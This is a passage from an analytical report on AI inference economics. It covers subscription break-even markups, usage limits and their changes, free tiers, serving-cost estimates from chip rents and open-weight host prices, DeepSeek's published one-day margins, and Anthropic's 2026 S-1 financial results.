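If the provider of the $200 plan above had the invented lab's 150% markup, a heavy user's usage, which costs $2,000 to serve, would sell for $5,000 through the API, 25 times the fee. The average subscriber's usage, which costs $157 to serve, would sell for about $390, nearly twice the fee, and the provider would still make money on the plan.

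For a subscriber who uses everything, the break-even markups are enormous.

| | Claude Max 20x | ChatGPT Pro 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $200 | $200 |
| Full allowance at API prices | $8,000 | $14,000 |
| Markup at which a fully used plan breaks even | 3,900% | 6,900% |
| Share of allowance at break-even, if API price is 4 times serving cost | 10% | 6% |
| Share of allowance at break-even, if API price is 10 times serving cost | 25% | 14% |

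SemiAnalysis assumed that API prices are four times serving cost, a ratio that DSHR's Blog calls implausibly high. Alderson argues in a blog post that the ratio is ten, because hosts sell open-weight models that Alderson guesses are similar in size for about a tenth of Anthropic's prices. The post responds to a claim in Forbes that a user on a $200 Claude plan could consume about $5,000 in compute. Alderson thinks the source of that figure mistook API prices for costs, and that the actual cost was about $500, which would make Anthropic's loss on such a user $300 instead of $4,800. At either ratio, Anthropic loses money on people who use up the largest plans, and the dispute is about how many such people there are.

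On the smaller plans, SemiAnalysis put the break-even point at about 20% of the allowance for Claude Pro and Max 5x, and 11.4% for ChatGPT Plus and Pro 5x. Figures on actual use are harder to find. Alderson cites Anthropic's figures that the average developer using Claude Code, its coding agent, used about $6 worth a day at API prices, and that 90% stayed under $12. Thirty days at $6 come to $180, so the average developer would cost Anthropic less than the $200 fee even if API prices included no markup. But that average probably includes people on the $20 plan, so average use on the $200 plan is likely to be higher.

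A table compiled by Quesma shows that the ratio of API value to subscription fee depends heavily on who is measured. Single heavy users got between 12 and 40 times their fee in API value. The company Pylon was paying $400,000 a year for Claude's Team plan and projected a bill of about $1.4 million on the metered Enterprise plan, a multiple of only 3.5. Anthropic earns $50,000 a year from Pylon if API prices are four times serving cost, but loses $160,000 if they are 2.5 times serving cost, as at the invented lab. People who publish their own token counts are mostly enthusiasts, so the multiple for a whole company is probably closer to the average.

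Generous usage limits are weak evidence about the API markup unless we know how much of the allowance subscribers use. CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026) argues that API prices must be almost entirely margin, because otherwise no business would give away usage worth 70 times the subscription fee at those prices. But 70 times the fee is the most an OpenAI subscriber can use, and few reach that limit. If the average subscriber on a plan used 5% of the allowance, the average multiple would be 3.5.

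The API price becomes relevant when chips are scarce, because a lab can't sell developers the tokens it gives to subscribers. But selling those tokens would add less to its revenue than the full API price.

### What the companies have said

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was losing money on the $200 Pro plan because people used it much more than expected (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*, 2025). This is the most direct statement by any lab that a plan lost money. Altman didn't say which costs he was counting, but his reference to heavy use suggests he meant the cost of serving users. If so, the average subscriber cost more than $200 a month to serve. The plan was only a month old at the time (Constellation Research, *OpenAI's Altman on AI agents, losing money on $200 per month*, 2025).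 The first people to pay ten times the ordinary fee probably expected to use it most, so the average cost of serving a subscriber may have fallen later.

On 28 July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits on its Pro and Max plans, in addition to the limits that reset every five hours. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. According to the announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes, some customers ran Claude Code around the clock, and one had "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". Anthropic didn't say whether that figure was its own cost or the usage's value at API prices. If it was the latter, $20,000 of usage might have cost Anthropic $2,000 on Alderson's estimate, or $5,000 on SemiAnalysis's assumption.

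### From flat fees to metered use in 2026

Forecasts of a plan's cost assume that most subscribers use little. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* explains that agents made that assumption invalid, because scripts and automated jobs can consume far more than a person typing. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* adds that usage has grown faster than the cost per token has fallen.

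Anthropic first responded by limiting which uses the fee covers. Schmalbach reports that in April 2026 the company stopped letting Pro and Max subscribers use their plans with third-party agent tools such as OpenClaw. Subscribers could still run Claude in those tools if they paid per token.

Anthropic also moved its largest customers to usage-based billing. Wallstreetcn's *Demand Surges, Computing Power Strained!* (2026) cites a report that this change to Claude Enterprise could double or triple the bills of heavy users. Forrester describes the terms as $10 a month for an office worker's seat or $20 for a programmer's, plus tokens at undiscounted API prices. The doubling or tripling is in line with Pylon's multiple of 3.5 and far below the multiples of individual enthusiasts. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison reports that OpenAI has also been moving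 business customers to API prices, and he thinks both labs now have a product that companies will pay full price for. A lab could make this change because it is more confident that customers will pay, or because it is losing money on them.

Companies that resell other labs' models have less choice. Cursor, a coding tool, pays Anthropic close to list price, so a user who consumes $5,000 of Claude at API prices costs Cursor about $5,000. The API-equivalent argument is therefore roughly correct for resellers. According to Pike's *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Cursor passes the cost on for its cloud agents by charging a markup over API prices.

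Microsoft's coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which offers models from several labs, gave up its flat-rate plans. Use grew so fast that Microsoft temporarily stopped accepting new individual subscribers (Neowin, *It's official*, 2026). From 1 June 2026, every plan included credits that customers spend at each model's listed API rates, a change GitHub (2026) called a step towards a sustainable business. Companies got extra credits for the first three months. On 1 September the credits fell from $30 to $19 per user on the Business plan and from $70 to $39 on Enterprise, while the fees stayed the same (DevTools Review, *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026*, 2026).

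Credits show the most usage a provider has to supply for a subscription fee. In late August, ChangeRadar's *GitHub Copilot* listed a $39 individual plan with $70 of credits and a $100 plan with $200. A customer who spends every credit on the $100 plan gets twice the fee in API value, compared with 40 times on Claude Max 20x in SemiAnalysis's test. GitHub breaks even on that customer if the models cost it half the list price. ChangeRadar also found that sign-ups for the individual plans were still on hold nearly three months after the switch to credits, which suggests that GitHub had problems other than heavy users on flat fees.

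### What a usage limit measures

A lab may limit use because a few subscribers would otherwise cost too much, in which case the limit reflects the highest cost per subscriber it thinks it can afford. It may also have too few chips to serve everyone at busy times, whatever they pay. Anthropic gave both reasons in 2025. In its announcement, it described a few customers as very costly to support. In its email to subscribers, posted on a forum by thebestmoshe (2025) in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, it cited effects on "system capacity" and also blamed account sharing and resale.

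The form of a usage limit partly indicates its purpose. A weekly limit caps what one subscriber can cost the company in a month but does little to prevent a surge in demand on Monday morning. A five-hour limit spreads demand out, though a subscriber who reaches it every time can still use a very large amount over a month.

Anthropic's changes in March 2026 were clearly aimed at demand during busy hours. From 13 to 28 March it doubled the five-hour allowance, but only outside 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). Before the offer ended, it made five-hour allowances run out faster during those weekday hours. PiunikaWeb (2026) cites an Anthropic employee's estimate that about 7% of users would hit a limit they hadn't hit before, but only about 2% of those on Max 20x. Weekly limits didn't change. A lab worried only about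 its monthly bill would have had little reason to vary limits by time of day.

Anthropic loosened its usage limits after agreeing in May to use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* credits this and other recent deals for the decision to double Claude Code's five-hour limits and end the peak-hour reduction on Pro and Max. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* describes the earlier caps as rationing to keep the servers from being overwhelmed.

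The weekly limits are harder to interpret. On 13 May, Anthropic temporarily raised them by 50% for Claude Code, then kept extending the offer. In late August it announced that the limits would be permanently set 25% above the original level from 14 September. Subscribers would therefore go from 150% to 125% of the original limit, a 17% cut, as the notice quoted by Reece (2026) acknowledged. In *The Raise That Is a Cut*, paddo (2026) counts four successive end dates in four months and argues that a promotion lasting that long is the real product. Anthropic may have cut the allowance because demand had caught up with the new chips, because heavy users were costing too much, or because the offer had already won the intended customers.

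These changes also affect the subsidy figures. SemiAnalysis published its results in June, while the 50% increase was in force. If it ran its test under the higher limit, the $8,000 ceiling on Claude Max 20x is equivalent to about $5,300 under the old limit, close to the $5,000 in Forbes, and about $6,700 under the limit from September. The apparent subsidy would have risen by half and then fallen by a sixth even if the cost of a token had not changed.

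Usage limits can also give clues about the relative costs of models. In 2025 Anthropic told Max 20x subscribers to expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4 or 24 to 40 hours of the larger Opus 4, according to VentureBeat. (A week has 168 hours, so only someone running several sessions at once could reach the Sonnet limit.) An hour of Opus therefore used as much of the allowance as 10 to 12 hours of Sonnet, although its API price was only five times as high. Perhaps people gave Opus jobs that used more tokens per hour, or Opus cost more to serve relative to its price, or Anthropic had especially few chips available for it.

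Cost and scarcity are hard to separate because they tend to move together. New chips add capacity and often lower the cost per token, and either change would loosen limits. During a shortage, serving heavy subscribers also means turning away API sales, so even a limit set purely to protect profits would tighten. One test is whether a lab sells extra use to subscribers who reach their limit. Anthropic did so in 2025 at standard API rates, which suggests it had some chips available and mainly objected to providing so much for $200.

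The latest change supports the same conclusion. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic renamed Max 20x as Ultra and dropped the five-hour cap for verified accounts but kept the weekly limit, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Apparently, Anthropic could now tolerate short bursts of use by its best-paying customers but still needed to limit their total use. The verification requirement may be meant to curb the account sharing that Anthropic complained about in 2025.

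### Free tiers

Labs offer free tiers mainly to find future subscribers. In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, including 50 million paying consumer subscribers, according to Willison. That is about 17 free users for each subscriber. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and costs $8 to serve, the remaining $12 covers those 17 users only if each costs less than 71 cents a month.

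A lab can spend more on free users if enough of them eventually subscribe. Suppose a free user costs 50 cents a month and 1% of free users subscribe each month. The lab then spends $50 on free service for each new subscriber. If each subscriber brings in $12 a month after serving costs, the lab recovers that $50 in a little over four months. If only 0.2% subscribe each month, the lab spends $250 per new subscriber and needs 21 months to recover it, by which time many will have cancelled. Outsiders can rarely observe the conversion rate, so they can't tell whether a free tier is a cheap way to find customers.

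Companies can keep free plans cheap more easily than paid ones because free users have little reason to complain about limits. In August 2026, GitHub's free Copilot plan allowed 50 chat requests and 2,000 code completions a month, and its models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. These limits keep the cost of even the heaviest free user low and let GitHub know the maximum in advance. Advertising can also cover the cost of serving free users who never subscribe, if they see enough of it. Some Chinese labs already have advertising income, according to Epoch AI, so a free service from one of them need not be a loss that the lab hopes to recover from subscribers.

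## Serving cost estimated from hardware and from open-weight hosts

Outsiders can also estimate serving cost without starting from a lab's own prices. One method divides a chip's hourly rent by the number of tokens it can produce in an hour. The other uses the prices of companies that host open-weight models, since many hosts sell the same model and competition should push their prices towards cost. Both methods work best when the model's size is public, and estimates for closed models involve more guesswork.

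### From chip-hours to tokens

The hardware method needs three numbers:

cost per million tokens = rent per chip-hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation)

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and produces 2,000 tokens a second across all its users. In an hour of constant work it produces 7.2 million tokens, so a million tokens cost $0.28. If customers' requests keep it busy only a quarter of the time, it produces 1.8 million tokens for the same $2, and a million tokens cost $1.11.

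Rent is the easiest of these numbers to narrow down, although what labs pay depends on private contracts. Lee's *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?* puts long-term rents for Nvidia's H100, the chip most published estimates assume, at about $1.75 to $2.50 an hour. The cost per token is 43% higher at the top of that range than at the bottom.

Tokens per second can vary far more, because they depend on software as well as on the chip. After DeepSeek released V4, AMD's engineers made it run more than 100 times as fast on AMD's chips within 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*. This is an extreme case because AMD's software barely worked at first, but an estimate for a newly released model can still go out of date within weeks.

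### Why serving many users at once is cheaper

To write one token, a chip reads the model's parameters from its memory and does arithmetic with them. For a single user, the reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, but the chip can read the parameters once for a batch, the group of requests it is serving at that moment.

Erdil starts with a model that fits on one chip. Let *N* be the number of parameters, *p* the number of bytes that store each one, *B* the number of bytes the chip reads per second, *C* the number of arithmetic operations it does per second, and *b* the number of users in the batch. Then

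time per token = the larger of *p* × *N* ÷ *B* and 2 × *N* × *b* ÷ *C*

and the chip time that each token uses up is this time divided by *b*.

An H100 can read 3.3 trillion bytes and do about 1,000 trillion operations a second. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, reading the parameters takes 4.8 milliseconds for each token, and the arithmetic for one user takes 0.016 milliseconds. A single user gets about 200 tokens a second, and at $2 an hour for the chip, a million tokens cost $2.69. With 300 users, the arithmetic still just fits into the 4.8 milliseconds of reading, so each user gets the same 200 tokens a second and the cost falls to slightly under one cent per million tokens. With 600 users, the arithmetic takes 9.6 milliseconds, so everyone's speed halves and the cost per token stops falling.

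These are ideal figures, and in practice each user's output slows well before the batch reaches 300. The chip also has to read stored data about each user's conversation, so a larger batch gives it more to read. Models too large for one chip run on several, which exchange results many times for every token, and a larger batch gives them more to exchange. The seller therefore has to choose between faster output and a lower cost per token.

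Spending more on chips increases speed only up to a point, because each chip has less data to read from memory but every exchange between chips takes longer. In Erdil's full model, Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, reaches its top speed of 189 tokens a second for one user on 24 H100s, and adding more chips slows it down.

### Long inputs, caching and long answers

The model stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, for every token it has read or written in a conversation. It normally reads the whole cache to write each new token, so new tokens cost more to produce as the conversation gets longer.

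Erdil works this out for Mistral Large 2, an open-weight model with 123 billion parameters. It stores about 360 kilobytes for each token of the conversation, so after 100,000 tokens the chips have to read 36 gigabytes to generate the next one. At $2 an hour per chip, this reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3 is designed to store only about 60 kilobytes per token, so the same step would cost about $1. Two models that cost about the same to serve on short questions can therefore differ several-fold in cost on long documents.

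Caching makes the input cheaper but not the output, because the chips still have to read the stored results whenever the model writes something.

Llama 3 70B would cost about $0.11 per million tokens if an H100 could use all the arithmetic speed it sustains in practice. The chip uses only about 17% of that speed when it writes output, because its arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data. Erdil expects it to use at least 50% when it reads input, since it can process many input tokens together. Input should therefore cost roughly a third as much as output for short conversations. Anthropic's and Google's price lists show a wider gap, with output priced at five to eight times as much as input.

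The cost of an answer also depends on its length. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell more than eightfold, but the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's price per token was higher. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated the price of completing whole benchmarks and found slower declines than Epoch AI had found per token, partly because newer models often write more.

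### The price of speed

Erdil's full model adds the time chips spend communicating and covers language models of different designs. For each language model, it searches many combinations of chip count and batch size for the cheapest way to reach each speed. This produces a curve, or frontier, on which faster service costs more. The table gives one point from each curve, for H100s at $2 an hour.

| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million output tokens | Chips | Users at once |
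|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 128 | $0.54 | 23 | 197 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 |
| GPT-4 (rumoured design) | 61 | $4.53 | 100 | 213 |

To pick these points, Erdil assumed that customers would pay up to 16 times as much per token for twice the speed, although Erdil found that a ratio of about 8 matched hosts' behaviour. A seller whose customers care less about speed would choose larger batches and have lower costs than those in the table.

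Cost also depends heavily on technical choices such as how many bytes store each parameter. The table assumes one byte per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B, which lets the model fit on one eight-chip server. At two bytes it needs several servers, and data moves about nine times more slowly between servers than within one. For that setup, Erdil estimates $7.33 per million tokens at 71 tokens a second, more than five times the table's cost for slightly more speed. His estimate uses the lower ratio of 8, which favours cheaper service, so the gap would be at least as wide if both used the same ratio. An outsider who didn't know how a lab stored its parameters could easily misjudge its costs several-fold.

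Erdil checked the model against data from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tracks the speeds and prices of AI services. The host Fireworks served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second for $0.20 per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second for $0.90 per million. According to a simplified version of the model, both speeds were within about a factor of two of the best achievable, and both prices were less than twice the cost of renting the chips.

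The full model did worse at first. Fireworks served the 70-billion-parameter model faster than the predicted frontier at that price, even at one byte per parameter. Erdil concluded that Fireworks must be using a technique such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Adding this to the cost model made it fit the data. Erdil says no factors were adjusted by hand, but the fit depends on an assumption about Fireworks' software that Erdil made after seeing its speed.

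A better test is the rule of thumb, implied by the model, that speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. If an 8-billion-parameter model runs at 400 tokens a second, one with 70 billion should run at 135 and one with 405 billion at 56. The leading hosts achieved about those speeds. Google's earlier measurements of its PaLM models on its own chips also fit the rule.

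SemiAnalysis now measures such curves directly. Its *InferenceX v2* describes an open-source benchmark that runs open-weight models on chips from different makers, so analysts no longer have to rely entirely on calculated speeds. Neither measured nor calculated speeds show how much of a particular company's chip capacity is in use.

### DeepSeek's figures for one day

On 1 March 2025, DeepSeek published the cost of serving its V3 and R1 models for the 24 hours that ended on 28 February. According to the Chinese technology site 智东西 (2025), it used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to meet an earlier set of American export rules. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, so the day's cost was

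226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072

DeepSeek calculated what customers would have paid if it had charged R1's prices for every token. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists those prices.

| | Tokens (billions) | R1 price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| New input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,920 |
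| Total | 776 | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total was $562,027, and the small difference comes from rounding the token counts. The revenue is 6.45 times the cost, a markup of 545%. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* followed DeepSeek in calling this a "cost profit margin". The equivalent gross margin is 84.5%.

DeepSeek's figures also allow a rough split of the cost between input and output. It reported that each server processed about 73,700 input tokens a second, including cached ones, or generated about 14,800 output tokens a second. At those rates, the day's input would take about 95 servers and its output about 131, which together nearly equal the reported average number of servers in use. Output therefore cost about $0.30 per million tokens, and new input cost about $0.14 if cached input cost nothing. R1's prices were about seven times cost for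 output and four times cost for new input. Cached input took very little computation, but at R1's price the revenue from it would have covered more than half of the day's chip bill.

Du's argument that reasoning is not inherently expensive depended on DeepSeek making a profit at R1's prices. These figures indicate that DeepSeek had a wide profit margin on the tokens it sold at those prices.

The low cost came with slow answers. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so a chip generating 1,850 tokens a second was serving nearly 90 users at once. Erdil's estimate for DeepSeek-V3 was $1.10 at 116 tokens a second. DeepSeek's service was less than a fifth as fast and cost a little over a quarter as much, which fits the trade-off between speed and cost, though the two figures also assume different chips and conversation lengths.

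The model's design also contributed. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but different users need different parameters, so the chips still have to read nearly all of them for a large batch. The design therefore lowers costs only when enough users share the reading. DeepSeek had enough traffic to spread the model over many servers and form very large batches, and its servers did calculations while they exchanged data. A small host with the same model and chips would struggle to match its costs.

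DeepSeek did not publish its actual revenue, which was much lower than the theoretical figure because the company charged less for V3 than for R1, gave discounts at night, and offered its website and app for free. To cover the chip rent, it needed to collect 15.5% of the theoretical revenue. If it had charged for a third of the tokens, at an average of half of R1's prices, it would have taken in about $93,700, only 8% more than the rent. The disclosure is therefore much stronger evidence about R1's list price than about whether DeepSeek's service made money that day.

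The markup also depends on how the serving cost is calculated. With Lee's range of rents, it would be between 416% and 638%. DeepSeek used up to 278 servers at peak, but at night it moved some to research and training and stopped counting them as a serving cost. A host with no other use for its chips would have had to pay for all 278 all day, which would raise the cost to $106,752 and lower the markup to 426%. DeepSeek's figure also excluded staff and model development. Under any of these assumptions about chips, R1's list price was still more than five times what it cost to serve.

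### What competing hosts charge

Few labs publish figures like DeepSeek's, but anyone can look up what hosts charge for open-weight models. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, collected these prices around the end of 2024. The institute's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) reports the results, averaging each host's input and output prices on the assumption of three input tokens for every output token.

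The cheapest hosts charged about $0.03 per million tokens for models with 8 billion parameters, $0.20 for 70 billion and $0.90 for 405 billion. A straight line through the lowest prices of nine models starts at $0.03 and rises by about $0.02 for every 10 billion parameters. The hardware method also predicts a linear rise, since the arithmetic per token is proportional to the number of parameters. Three of the five mixture-of-experts models in the data cost about as much as an ordinary model whose size lies between their active and total parameter counts, and the other two cost more.

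The two methods roughly agree. If input costs a third as much as output, Erdil's estimates become about $0.14 for Llama 3 70B and $0.66 for Llama 3.1 405B under MIRI's three-to-one mix. The cheapest hosts charged 48% and 37% more, respectively. DeepSeek's figures imply a cost of about $0.18 for DeepSeek-V3 with the same mix and no caching, and the cheapest host charged $0.25, or 40% more. (MIRI left this host out because it stored the parameters at lower precision, but DeepSeek itself trained and served the model mostly at that precision.) The close agreement is partly luck, because Erdil's costs are for fast service and cheap hosts are often slow. Still, it makes it more plausible that the cheapest hosts were selling near cost and not far below it.

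Most hosts charged much more than the lowest price. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median was about $0.70 and the highest price was $2.90, more than 14 times the lowest. On AWS, Llama 3 70B cost $2.86 while its successor of the same size cost $0.72. Some expensive hosts may offer faster or more reliable service, and some customers may simply buy from a company they already use. Demirer and colleagues found that customers respond only weakly to price differences between hosts from day to day, which is consistent with this. Competition may explain the lowest price for a model, but it doesn't bring every seller's price close to cost.

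Newer prices also tend to rise with model size. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimated costs for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models from the host Groq's price for the 32-billion-parameter model, about $0.36 per million tokens with four input tokens for every output token. Scaling that price down in proportion to size gave $0.05, $0.09 and $0.16 for the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The average prices at three other hosts were $0.05, $0.09 and $0.17.

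This supports a simple rule for predicting prices, but it is weak evidence about cost, because both sides of the comparison are prices. Hosts could produce the same pattern by setting prices according to model size. Prices for a given size also vary by host. MIRI's line would put a 32-billion-parameter model at about $0.10, less than a third of Groq's price. Groq runs models on its own unusually fast chips, so some of the difference is probably a premium for speed.

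### What an assumed markup does to the answer

Researchers who need the cost of serving a hosted model often estimate it by taking the price and assuming a markup. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, a September 2026 paper, proposes an auction in which hosts bid to answer a customer's queries and the winner receives roughly the second-lowest cost. To test the auction, the paper estimates each host's cost by dividing average list prices by 1.25. It calls this a 25% margin, but it is a 25% markup, or a 20% gross margin. The paper describes the figure as arbitrary.

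An answer from Llama 3.1 8B had a list price of 53.8 millionths of a dollar in their main test on science questions. The implied cost depends on the markup:

| Assumed markup | Implied cost (millionths of a dollar) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48.9 |
| 20% | 44.8 |
| 25% | 43.0 |
| 40% | 38.4 |

A 21% difference between the highest and lowest costs is enough to change the paper's results. Its three tests used the same list prices but different markups. With a 25% markup for every model, customers in the auction paid 12% less than the list price of the cheapest suitable model. With a 40% markup for Llama 3.1 8B and a 10% markup for its rival Qwen2.5-7B, customers paid about 1% more than the list price. With those two markups reversed, Qwen became the cheaper model to serve and customers paid 28% less than its list price.

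The range may also be too narrow. The average list price of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of 2025 was about $0.12 per million tokens, while the cheapest hosts in MIRI's data had sold models of that size for $0.03 a year earlier. If $0.03 covers the cost, the markup on the average price is above 300%, and the answer costs about 13 millionths of a dollar to serve, less than a third of the paper's main estimate. The average host's costs might be higher than the cheapest host's, but probably not four times as high. Estimating cost from an assumed markup is safer with a model's lowest price, because that price leaves less room for a large markup.

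### From open-weight models to closed ones

To estimate a closed model's serving cost, analysts look for an open-weight model of similar ability and assume that it costs about as much to serve. The calculation is

lab's serving cost = host's price ÷ (1 + host's markup) × relative cost

where relative cost is how many times more the lab spends than the host to serve a million tokens. Suppose a lab charges $10 per million tokens and hosts charge $1 for the open-weight model.

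| Host's position | Relative cost | Lab's serving cost | Lab's markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks even | 1 | $1.00 | 900% |
| Earns a 40% markup | 1 | $0.71 | 1,300% |
| Sells at half its cost | 1 | $2.00 | 400% |
| Breaks even | 3 | $3.00 | 233% |
| Sells at half its cost | 3 | $6.00 | 67% |

The first row is essentially Alderson's argument that Anthropic's API prices are about ten times its serving cost. Its weak point is the relative cost, because Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models. Similar benchmark scores don't show that two models are similar in size, since a newer or better-trained model can match one several times its size. The open-weight models in these comparisons may also be unusually cheap to run, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have worked hard on designs that need less memory and arithmetic.

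MIRI also used its line in reverse, to estimate the largest ordinary model that a lab could sell at a given price without losing money. The estimate was 2.8 trillion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2 trillion for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. MIRI expected the true sizes to be smaller, in which case both models sold for more than they cost to serve. These estimates assume that the labs could serve a model as cheaply as the cheapest hosts.

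A big lab may well do better than that. *How Fast Is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, a LessWrong post, notes that large providers may have economies of scale and that some techniques help only with enough traffic. One is continuous batching, which lets a new request join a batch as soon as another finishes. A lab that also trains models can use its chips for research when customers are asleep, as DeepSeek does. But a lab that promises quick answers has to keep spare chips for busy hours and run smaller batches. Its customers may also send much longer inputs than the tests assume, as users of coding agents tend to. An outsider can't tell which effects are larger, so the relative cost could be above or below one even for two models of the same size.

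Hosts might also sell at a loss to win customers. MIRI considered this plausible because it estimated that the whole industry spent less than $10 billion on inference in 2024, a small sum compared with what companies were investing in data centres. A low price from one host is therefore weak evidence of a low serving cost. The evidence is stronger when several hosts with no model of their own to promote charge about the same for months. Hosts also pay nothing to develop the models they sell, so their prices can't be used to estimate a lab's development cost.

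Estimates of the ratio of GPT-4's price to its serving cost vary widely. At its launch in 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens with MIRI's mix of input and output. Its design is only rumoured, and MIRI treated it as equivalent to an ordinary model with 950 billion parameters. The launch price was about 18 times the serving cost implied by the cheapest hosts' prices, 4.5 times that implied by Together AI's, and twice that implied by Microsoft's. MIRI settled on a ratio between 1 and 10. Erdil's estimate of $4.53 per million output tokens, against a list price of $60, gives a ratio of about 13. Both methods assume chips and software from 2024 or later, and GPT-4 must have been more expensive to run in early 2023, so the true ratio at launch was probably lower than the highest of these estimates.

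One can calculate how much more a closed model would have to cost to serve than an open one for its markup to disappear, without guessing its actual cost. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that the price of closed models on OpenRouter was on average six times that of open ones. If the hosts of open models break even, the average closed model would have to cost six times as much to serve as an open one to make no money on serving. If hosts charge half their cost, it would have to cost only three times as much, and a closed model could easily be that much more expensive to run.

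The gap for an individual model can be larger. According to Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, was priced roughly 88% lower per token than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If Kimi's price just covered its serving cost, Anthropic would have earned nothing on Opus only if Opus cost more than eight times as much to serve as Kimi. If Moonshot was selling at half its serving cost, that multiple falls to just over four. Opus could have been that much more expensive to serve, but Anthropic would then have been selling its most capable model of the time with no margin to pay for research, which seems unlikely.

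## Anthropic's registration statement

A company must file a registration statement, or S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it can sell shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and added third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. Two smaller Chinese labs had already listed their shares that year, but Anthropic was the first stand-alone lab of its size to publish accounts. Because the accounts cover the whole company, they don't show the cost of any one model, but they include the company's total compute bill, which sets an upper limit on the cost of serving.

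### Revenue, costs and the operating result

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing). In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.286 billion and compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). In the third quarter, revenue was $16.956 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*) and compute expense was $9.863 billion (吕, 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*).

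Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) report in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that compute costs rose 64% in the second quarter. That figure is enough to divide the first half's compute costs between its two quarters.

| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.39 | 5.56 | 9.86 |
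| All other operating costs | 3.01 | 5.02 | 7.66 |
| Operating result | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Adjusted operating result | −0.62 | 2.24 | 2.46 |

The adjusted result leaves out share-based pay, non-cash charitable donations and the cost of legal settlements. Auditors have checked the annual accounts but not the 2026 quarterly accounts.

The operating result compares revenue with something close to full cost. By that measure, Anthropic spent 92 cents for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.03 in the third.

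### The $80.7 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue, but very little of that was spent on AI. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. It records these notes at their current value and counts any rise as a loss.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and an investor lends it $1 billion through notes that will convert into 1% of its shares. If investors later value the company at $300 billion, the notes are worth $3 billion, and the company records a $2 billion loss that involves no spending. A lab with such notes therefore reports a larger loss when its valuation rises.

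Parekh traces $72.4 billion of the net loss to convertible notes and similar instruments, and another $8.8 billion to agreements under which investors would buy notes. Together, these items slightly exceed the whole net loss. Revaluation also accounted for $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter.

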